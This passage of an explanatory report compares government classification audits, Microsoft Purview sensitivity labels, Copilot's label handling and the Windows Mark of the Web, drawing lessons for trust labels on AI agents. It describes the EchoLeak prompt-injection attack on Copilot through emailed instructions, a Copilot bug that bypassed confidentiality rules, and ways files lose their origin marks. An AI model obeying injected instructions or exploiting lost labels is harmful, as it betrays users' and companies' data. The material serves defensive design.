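In fiscal 2024, ISOO's inspectors checked 161 documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The drop from 84% doesn't show that marking has improved, since the agencies were different and the inspectors may have applied different checks. But missing source information was a problem in both samples. In GAO's, 42% of the documents failed to give the required information about their sources, and the most common fault in ISOO's was citing "multiple sources" without listing them.

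When a classified document lacks a source list, its label can't be traced to the decision behind it. If an official later declassifies a radar's range, nobody can easily find the documents that are Secret only because they mention it. Software that doesn't record what an agent's notes derive from has the same problem when a company revokes trust in a source.

The guides have faults too. CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) summarizes reviews from 2013 and 2016 by the inspectors general, or internal auditors, of 13 agencies. Inspectors general at five of the agencies sampled a total of 472 guides. At four of those five, most guides lacked required elements, such as how to challenge an incorrect classification. All 13 inspectors general reported problems with derivative classification in 2013, and 11 still did in 2016.

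In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not adequately developed or maintained its classification guides, so different programs could classify similar information differently. Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022) does not give the number of guides behind that finding. ISOO's sample for fiscal 2024 included only nine guides, but eight were deficient in some way. Another agency's guide met the requirements, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed knew it existed.

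An error in a classification guide matters more than an error in a single document, because everyone who follows the guide repeats it. A wrong trust level on an agent's tool spreads in the same way.

Software helps with the routine part of marking. ISOO recommends tools that fill in the markings on emails, and in 2017 it found that agencies with fewer marking errors used tools and templates. Those agencies also had quality checks and better self-inspections, so the tools may not be the only reason they made fewer errors. The inspectors general found that some agencies' marking tools were inaccurate and out of date.

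### Correct markings on information that isn't secret

Critics object that most of these audits test the wrong thing. In 2013, the Pentagon's inspector general reported faults in 70% of the documents it reviewed and in every email. The Federation of American Scientists replied in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* that the review covered how staff classify information but ignored what they classify and why. The group also noted that over-classification has no generally accepted definition for an auditor to apply.

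The Federation of American Scientists' *IG Finds Classification Program at EPA Full of Errors* makes the same complaint about an audit of the Environmental Protection Agency. None of the 19 derivative documents in the audit fully met the requirements, but one of the faults was a paragraph marked with one slash instead of the required two.

The critics have a point, since a correctly marked document may contain nothing that needs protection. There is less evidence on whether information needed its classification than on whether it was marked correctly. GAO questioned the classification itself in 29 of the 111 documents it reviewed (26%), often because officials had treated similar information differently within one document. A senior Pentagon official told Congress in 2004 that perhaps half of all classified information was over-classified, including information classified at too high a level,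 but this was a guess.

In fiscal 2017, people with access to classified information made 721 formal challenges to classifications. Agencies upheld 88% of the classifications and overturned 8% at least in part. An appeals panel with members from several agencies has fully upheld agencies' decisions only 7% of the time, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019).

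The two figures cover different kinds of cases. The panel mostly hears requests from the public, who tend to ask for old records, and secrets become less important with age. Its 7% figure suggests that many labels outlast the reason for them, and that a second opinion from outside the agency can change the outcome. It doesn't mean that officials wrongly classified the other 93% at the start.

### Why officials classify too much

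The usual explanation for overclassification is that officials can expect to be blamed if they mark a document too low and an enemy learns something from it, whereas marking it too high harms other people. Those people include allies, the public and colleagues who can't read the document, and few of them will ever know who chose the label.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a piece of information would do harm, *L* the cost of wrongly releasing it and *H* the cost of wrongly withholding it. Classifying it is worthwhile if

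*pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

Suppose a wrong release harms the country 20 times as much as a wrong refusal. The country should then want officials to classify anything with more than a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of doing harm. But if an official feels all the harm of a wrong release and only 1% of the harm of a wrong refusal, the official's threshold is 0.01 / 20.01, or about 1 in 2,000. These numbers are made up, but the threshold will be too low whenever the official feels a smaller share of the harm from a wrong refusal than from a wrong release.

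The rules are meant to correct this. The order provides for penalties for improper classification as well as for leaks, and a separate law lets agencies reward staff who classify accurately. But none of the 13 inspectors general found an agency that had given such a reward, and none reported a penalty for an inappropriate classification. Their findings show that officials weren't rewarded for accuracy, but they don't measure how often officials face consequences for classifying something too low, so that half of the explanation rests more on reasoning than on data.

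Vague standards make caution easier. Lauren Harper writes in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, that the CIA may insist on keeping a document secret after the State Department has approved its release. Harper wants Congress to define "damage to the national security", impose financial penalties on the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, and pay staff who successfully challenge a label. In the model, the penalties and rewards would make officials feel more of *H*.

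Staff who carefully follow overly cautious guides will be overly cautious too. In fiscal 2017, agencies released only 55% of the pages they reviewed for automatic declassification. ISOO had rated the reviewers fairly highly for following their guidance, so it concluded that the guidance was too averse to risk. Checking only whether reviewers had followed the rules would not have revealed the problem with the guidance.

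Staff also seldom challenge classification decisions. There were 721 challenges in fiscal 2017, about one for every 69,000 derivative decisions made that year. Six large intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, reported three challenges in total.

### What the system costs and how much is waiting

Many of the latest official figures are nine years old.

| Measure | Latest official figure | Period |
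|---|---|---|
| Government spending on classification | $18.39 billion | Fiscal 2017 |
| Contractors' spending | $1.49 billion | Fiscal 2017 |
| Original decisions | 58,501 | Fiscal 2017 |
| Derivative decisions | About 49 million | Fiscal 2017 |
| Requests for declassification review waiting over a year | 20,556 | Fiscal 2017 |
| Full-time-equivalent declassification staff | 1,384 | Fiscal 2024 |
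| Appeals waiting for the panel | Over 1,200 | August 2026 |

Harper explains that ISOO stopped publishing government-wide counts of decisions because the agencies' data was so poor. The cost data has similar problems. Agencies told ISOO they spent $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO can't tell whether spending actually changed that much or agencies changed how they counted it.

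The largest security classification expenses in 2017 were vetting staff, guarding buildings, protecting computer systems, and managing the program. Marking a page "Secret" costs almost nothing, but the government then has to protect that page for years. Attaching a restrictive label to an agent's data also costs almost nothing, but the company later has to deal with blocked tasks and approvals.

Removing classification labels is the slow part. The appeals panel had 1,217 cases waiting when ISOO reported on fiscal 2018, and it still has over 1,200. More than half reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline for its own decision. Declassification staff fell by 26% in a year, from the 1,877 that ISOO reported for fiscal 2023.

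Some agencies hope that software will help. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a research laboratory that is testing AI models on real data to see which could help with declassification. It also describes a visit to the CIA to see tools that speed up its reviews. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has merged its guides into one, which is in a searchable online tool. The merged guide states why each item needs protection, what damage its release could do, and how staff can refer to it in unclassified terms. A policy for an agent could include the same three things. The last would be especially useful, because an agent that knows an acceptable alternative can often finish its task.

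### When computers enforced the labels

On paper, a label works only if people obey it. The Bell-LaPadula rules of the 1970s let a computer enforce it. Let ℓ(*s*) be the level at which a program is running and ℓ(*o*) the level of a file. The program may

read *o* only if ℓ(*s*) ≥ ℓ(*o*), and

write to *o* only if ℓ(*o*) ≥ ℓ(*s*).

If a program *s* reads file *a* and writes to file *b*, it follows that ℓ(*b*) ≥ ℓ(*s*) ≥ ℓ(*a*), where ℓ is the security level. The contents of a Top Secret file therefore can't end up in a Secret one, even if an enemy wrote the program. Label checks on agents give the same kind of assurance.

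The rules made ordinary work awkward. An officer reading a Top Secret plan could not send an unclassified message from the same session, even one about the time of a meeting, and had to start another session at a lower level and type it there. Moving text to a lower level required a "trusted" program exempt from the rule on writing, and usually a person to review the text. The mathematical guarantee didn't cover those exemptions, so security depended on how well the exempt programs were written and how carefully the reviewers read.

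Other systems let the level float. ADEPT-50, a military time-sharing system of the late 1960s, kept track of the highest classification a user's session had touched and applied it to new files. Engineers call this a high-water mark, because the level rises with each more sensitive file and never falls. Suppose that 3% of files are Top Secret and a user opens 40 files at random. The chance that the session is Top Secret by the end is

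1 − 0.97^40 ≈ 70%.

Once a user's session rises to Top Secret, everything the user writes in it is Top Secret too, even if it draws only on unclassified files. When colleagues open those new files, their sessions also rise, and the Top Secret share of the collection keeps growing. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* describes a chronic tendency towards over-classification in such systems. Label creep in agents is the same process, except that the label that spreads marks text as untrusted rather than secret.

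Much of the government takes a cruder approach and runs separate networks, such as SIPRNet for Secret material and JWICS for Top Secret, with staff moving between them. ISOO observed in 2017 that although the order has three levels of classification, agencies in practice had only two levels each of computer security, clearance and physical protection. A company could copy this by running one agent that reads outside mail but can't pay anyone, and another that makes payments using only the company's own records. It would lose some convenience but have far fewer labels to get right.

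### Secrecy is a different problem from trust

The people who write government labels have passed background checks, and most of them want the system to work. The author of a classified report usually marks it. An agent's labels, however, often describe text written by strangers, some of whom want to mislead the agent.

The audits are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent's labels would be wrong. Software that copies the sender's domain onto every message won't omit its sources, as tired officials do. But most of the officials' errors were harmless slips that nobody was trying to exploit, while an agent's labels have to withstand attackers.

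Government classification also deals almost entirely with confidentiality, while the labels that stop prompt injection deal with integrity. The government's experience applies fairly well to an agent's confidentiality labels, such as those on a payroll file, but some of its lessons are reversed for integrity labels. Secrets usually become less sensitive over time, so it makes sense for information to become open when its classification expires. A fraudulent email doesn't become more trustworthy with age, and an approved source can become untrustworthy. When a trust label expires, the data should therefore become untrusted until somebody checks the source again.

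The incentives may also be the reverse of those in government. A historian who wants a needlessly secret file can wait years for an answer, and the official who classified it may have retired by then. A clerk whose invoice payment fails will complain that afternoon, probably to the team that wrote the label. Such complaints should get over-restrictive labels corrected much faster than in government. They could also push developers to mark too many sources as trusted, because doing so ends the complaints and no one will notice a mistake until an attacker exploits it.

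## Lessons from labels in company software

Companies label confidential documents, and their software now enforces some of those labels on AI assistants. Windows gives downloaded files an integrity label, which records where they came from.

### Who labels a company's documents

Purview, Microsoft's data-protection software, attaches "sensitivity labels" to files and emails. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, a company might define five, from Personal and Public to Highly Confidential. Each item can have only one. The label is plain text in the file's metadata, so it travels with the file and other companies' programs can read it. A label can encrypt the file, add a watermark, or just record how sensitive the file is.

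Staff choose labels from a menu in programs such as Word and Outlook. An administrator can set a default label, or stop people from saving a file until they choose one. Both increase the number of labelled files, but Microsoft warns that they can also produce inaccurate labels if staff are untrained. It also says labelling works noticeably less well with more than five main labels. By default, people have to give a reason for lowering a label but not for raising one, which probably encourages over-labelling, as in government.

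Software can also pick a label from the content, and Microsoft offers two versions:

- *In Office programs.* While someone writes, the software looks for patterns such as credit card numbers, or uses classifiers trained to recognise certain kinds of document. It applies or suggests a label, which the author can reject.
- *On the server.* The software checks saved files, and emails as people send or receive them. The author has no say, so an administrator first runs the policy in a simulation to see what it would label.

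Neither version replaces a label that a person chose, unless an administrator lets the server raise it.

The server version does not label emails already in mailboxes. In Office programs, people can save a file or send an email before the software has finished checking it, and the software skips very large spreadsheets, according to Microsoft's *Sensitivity labels are automatically applied or recommended for your files and emails*. Labeling old files also takes time. The server could label at most 100,000 files a day until Microsoft announced a limit of up to 500,000 in *Auto-labeling scale increase for SharePoint and OneDrive* (2026). Labeling 20 million files would take at least 200 days under the old limit and at least 40 under the new one.

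There are few good figures on how many documents have labels. Microsoft (2023) says that over 80% of corporate data is "dark", or unclassified, but the figure comes from an e-book that promotes the company's own classifiers. Unclassified data is also a broader category than unlabelled documents.

### What Copilot does with a label

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions using emails and files its user can open. When an answer draws on several items, Copilot shows the highest of their labels. Since July 2026, it has also given each file it generates the highest label among the file's sources, the same rule used for classified government documents. Kusenberg (2026), an IT consultant, tested this in *Copilot Created the Document* by asking Copilot to turn a Highly Confidential conversation about an invented acquisition into a Word report. The report was labelled Highly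 Confidential.

A label does not by itself stop Copilot from reading a file. When a label encrypts a file, Copilot uses the contents only if the user has permission to copy from it. Without encryption, an administrator has to write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes items with certain labels. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" even though no rule applies to that label.

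The exclusion is incomplete even when a rule exists. According to Microsoft, a blocked file still appears among the answer's citations, and a title like "March redundancies" reveals a good deal. A label on a meeting invitation covers the text but not the time or the recipients, so Microsoft warns that Copilot returns those details without the label.

Until 2026, the rule also worked only on files in Microsoft's online storage, because the software looked up each label through the file's web address. The rule did not apply to a file on a laptop, even if it had the same label. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) describes a fix scheduled for April and May, in which Office reads the label from the file and passes it on.

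A rule that looks for labels lets unlabelled files through. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control, planned for January 2027, that will keep items out of answers from Cowork, one of Microsoft's Copilot tools, if Purview has recognised them as sensitive but nobody has labelled them.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although their companies had rules against it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue". Copilot was picking up messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, but other folders appeared unaffected. By 10 February, Microsoft was distributing a fix. The site's author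 then sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a message but could not disclose the contents.

The software did not enforce the companies' rules in two folders, even though the rules were suitable and the labels were correct and still attached to the emails. It therefore did not meet Anderson's definition of a reference monitor, which has to check every access.

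Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That is believable, since the messages were in the user's own folders. But companies write these rules to keep confidential text out of Copilot's answers, which people may paste into other documents. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably include the incoming emails they reply to, so other people's words were probably exposed to Copilot too.

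A simple calculation shows why one missed check can undo so much other work. If the three steps fail independently, the share of confidential items that the system protects is

share labelled × share that keep the label × share that the rule checks.

Multiplying illustrative values of 90%, 95% and 98% gives about 84%. In the two faulty folders, the last figure was zero for at least some messages, so better labelling would not have protected them. Checking Sent Items looked to Office365ITPros like an easy test to run before release. A company can run a similar test on its own agents after each update by putting a labelled message in every folder and asking for it.

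### Keeping outside email away from Copilot

In July 2026, Microsoft was testing a Copilot rule based on integrity. Office365ITPros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that the rule stops Copilot from using any email from outside the company. Microsoft aims to reduce prompt injection and the influence of untrusted data. In an earlier attack called EchoLeak, someone emailed malicious instructions for Copilot to process.

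The software compares the sender's domain with the company's list of its own domains, so nobody has to label anything. The messages stay in the inbox, but Copilot can't find them. The rule also covers old mail as soon as it takes effect, so a user can get a different answer to the same question. By contrast, if an administrator edits a sensitivity label's settings, files that already have the label keep the earlier settings.

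For the supplier's email, this rule would stop the fraudulent account number from reaching Copilot through the mailbox, but it would also stop the clerk from using Copilot to find out what the supplier is owed. Office365ITPros suggests applying the rule only to people whom attackers are likely to target, such as executives. The test version treats mail from a sister company as external, even if the two companies have set up Microsoft's feature for trusting each other. Mail from an intruder in a colleague's account would presumably count as internal. Microsoft plans a general release in late January 2027.

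### The mark on downloaded files

The Windows label for files from the internet is called the Mark of the Web. text/plain (2016), a blog by Eric Lawrence, who works on security at Microsoft, explains how it works:

1. A browser, mail program or chat program saves a file from the internet. It writes the mark itself or calls a Windows function that does so.
2. The mark goes into a hidden stream of data attached to the file, named Zone.Identifier. It contains a number for the file's origin, such as 3 for the internet. Since Windows 10 it can also include the web address.
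3. When somebody opens the file, some programs read the number and take precautions. Word, for instance, opens a marked document in Protected View, a restricted mode that tries to block malicious content.

If a page on an ordinary website links to a file on a trusted one, Windows records the less trusted of the two origins. FIDES combines its labels in the same way.

The receiving computer writes the mark, so the mark doesn't depend on the sender's claims, but it works only if the programs that save and open files support it. Windows checks a marked program when a user opens it in Windows Explorer, but not when somebody starts it from a command line. A program may also save a file briefly before adding the mark, and text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022) warns that, in rare cases, another program can open the file during that gap.

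### How files lose the mark

The table shows what happens to the mark in some common situations.

| What happens to the file | What happens to the mark |
|---|---|
| Someone copies it to a USB stick that uses the older FAT32 format | Windows drops it |
| Someone downloads it with the command-line tool curl | Nothing writes it |
| The OneDrive program syncs it from the company's online storage | Nothing writes it |
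| Someone unpacks it with Windows Explorer | Explorer copies it to the unpacked file |
| Someone unpacks it with 7-Zip version 15.14 | 7-Zip drops it |
| Someone ticks "Unblock" in the file's properties | Windows removes it |

Attackers exploit the archive problem by packing a malicious program into an archive or disk image and hoping that the victim's software won't copy the mark to the contents. They may add a password so virus scanners can't look inside, and give the victim the password in the email. Explorer handles ordinary archives well. Digital Detective's *Forensic Analysis of the Zone.Identifier Stream* found that Explorer marks every extracted file and adds a link back to the archive, so an investigator can trace the file's origin.

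7-Zip, a popular free alternative, later added an option to copy the mark, but the copying could still fail. The vulnerability record CVE-2025-0411 describes a specially built archive whose contents 7-Zip extracted without the mark.

Here the label and the checks can both be sound, but the label isn't passed along, as when an agent's memory drops one. The loss is hard to notice because a file without a mark looks just like one the user created. Windows can't treat every unmarked file as dangerous, since most files on a computer have never had a mark.

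### Macros in Office documents

Macros are small programs inside Office documents, and attackers often use them to install malware. Before 2022, someone who opened a marked document with macros saw a warning and a button to enable them. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the change that removed the button. The change reached users of preview versions in April 2022, the main release in July, and companies on the slowest update schedule in January 2023.

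Office now goes through these checks when somebody opens a marked document:

1. If the document is in a folder the company has designated as trusted, the macros run.
2. If a publisher on the computer's trusted list has signed the macros, they run.
3. If the company has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled macros in this document before the change, they run.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

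Under the fourth check, an old approval still counts after the rule it was given under no longer applies. Trusted folders also need care, because anyone who can save a file there can get its macros to run. To get past the block on a single document, the user has to open its properties and tick "Unblock". This still leaves the decision to the user, but it is harder to do by reflex than clicking a button in a warning.

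The effect on attacks is hard to isolate, partly because attackers can switch to other file types. text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2024) describes one such attack, GrimResource, which researchers documented in 2024. The attacker sends a file for Microsoft Management Console, a tool for administering Windows. If the victim accepts a standard security warning, the attacker can run any code.

Microsoft responded by blocking such files outright if they come from the internet. This disrupts very little legitimate use, because nearly all legitimate files of this type are already installed on the computer. The check also treats a file as untrusted if Windows can't establish its origin, but administrators can still allow files from their own network.

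A strict origin rule suits this type of file because few legitimate ones arrive from outside. It would not suit PDF invoices, which normally come from outside even when they are legitimate. Windows lets most downloaded files open without a warning, and the mark would not protect against a thief's account number in an invoice.

### The reputation check

Downloaded programs fall between these two cases. Many people install legitimate software from the web, so blocking it all would be impractical, but malware arrives the same way. Windows therefore combines the mark with a judgement made when the user opens the program. Explorer has SmartScreen, a Microsoft service, check the program's reputation. Windows also runs any antivirus scanners, checks the program's digital signature and asks the user to confirm.

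The reputation check can distinguish a well-known browser's installer from malware, which the mark can't do because both files come from the internet. The check can also use recent information, so if Microsoft identifies a program as malicious a day after someone downloads it, the check can still catch it when they open it. The mark is more useful for a document nobody has seen before, because Office can block its macros without knowing the document's reputation.

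The weakness of the combination is that the reputation check depends on the mark. If an archive program drops the mark, opening the file doesn't trigger the lookup, even if Microsoft already knows that the program is malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of malicious downloads lose the mark and that SmartScreen misses 5% of those it checks. The two together then miss

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%.

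If the two checks each examined every file and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. An agent that sends an action to a reviewer only when text labeled untrusted is involved has the same weakness, because if the label is lost, the action isn't reviewed either.

Smart App Control, an optional feature of Windows 11, depends less on the mark than SmartScreen does. SmartScreen checks only the program that the user opens, whereas Smart App Control evaluates all the code that Windows loads, including the program's libraries and scripts, so it can examine code that arrived without a mark. It also always refuses to open some types of file if they carry the mark.

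The reputation check can also erase the record it relies on. text/plain reported in 2023 that Windows 11 removes the mark from a program after the check. Other software then can't tell that the program came from the internet. If Microsoft later discovers that the program is malicious, there is no mark left to prompt another lookup. It would be safer to keep the record of origin and store the check's result beside it, as SmartScreen seems to have begun doing in 2022 for downloads in Microsoft's Edge browser.
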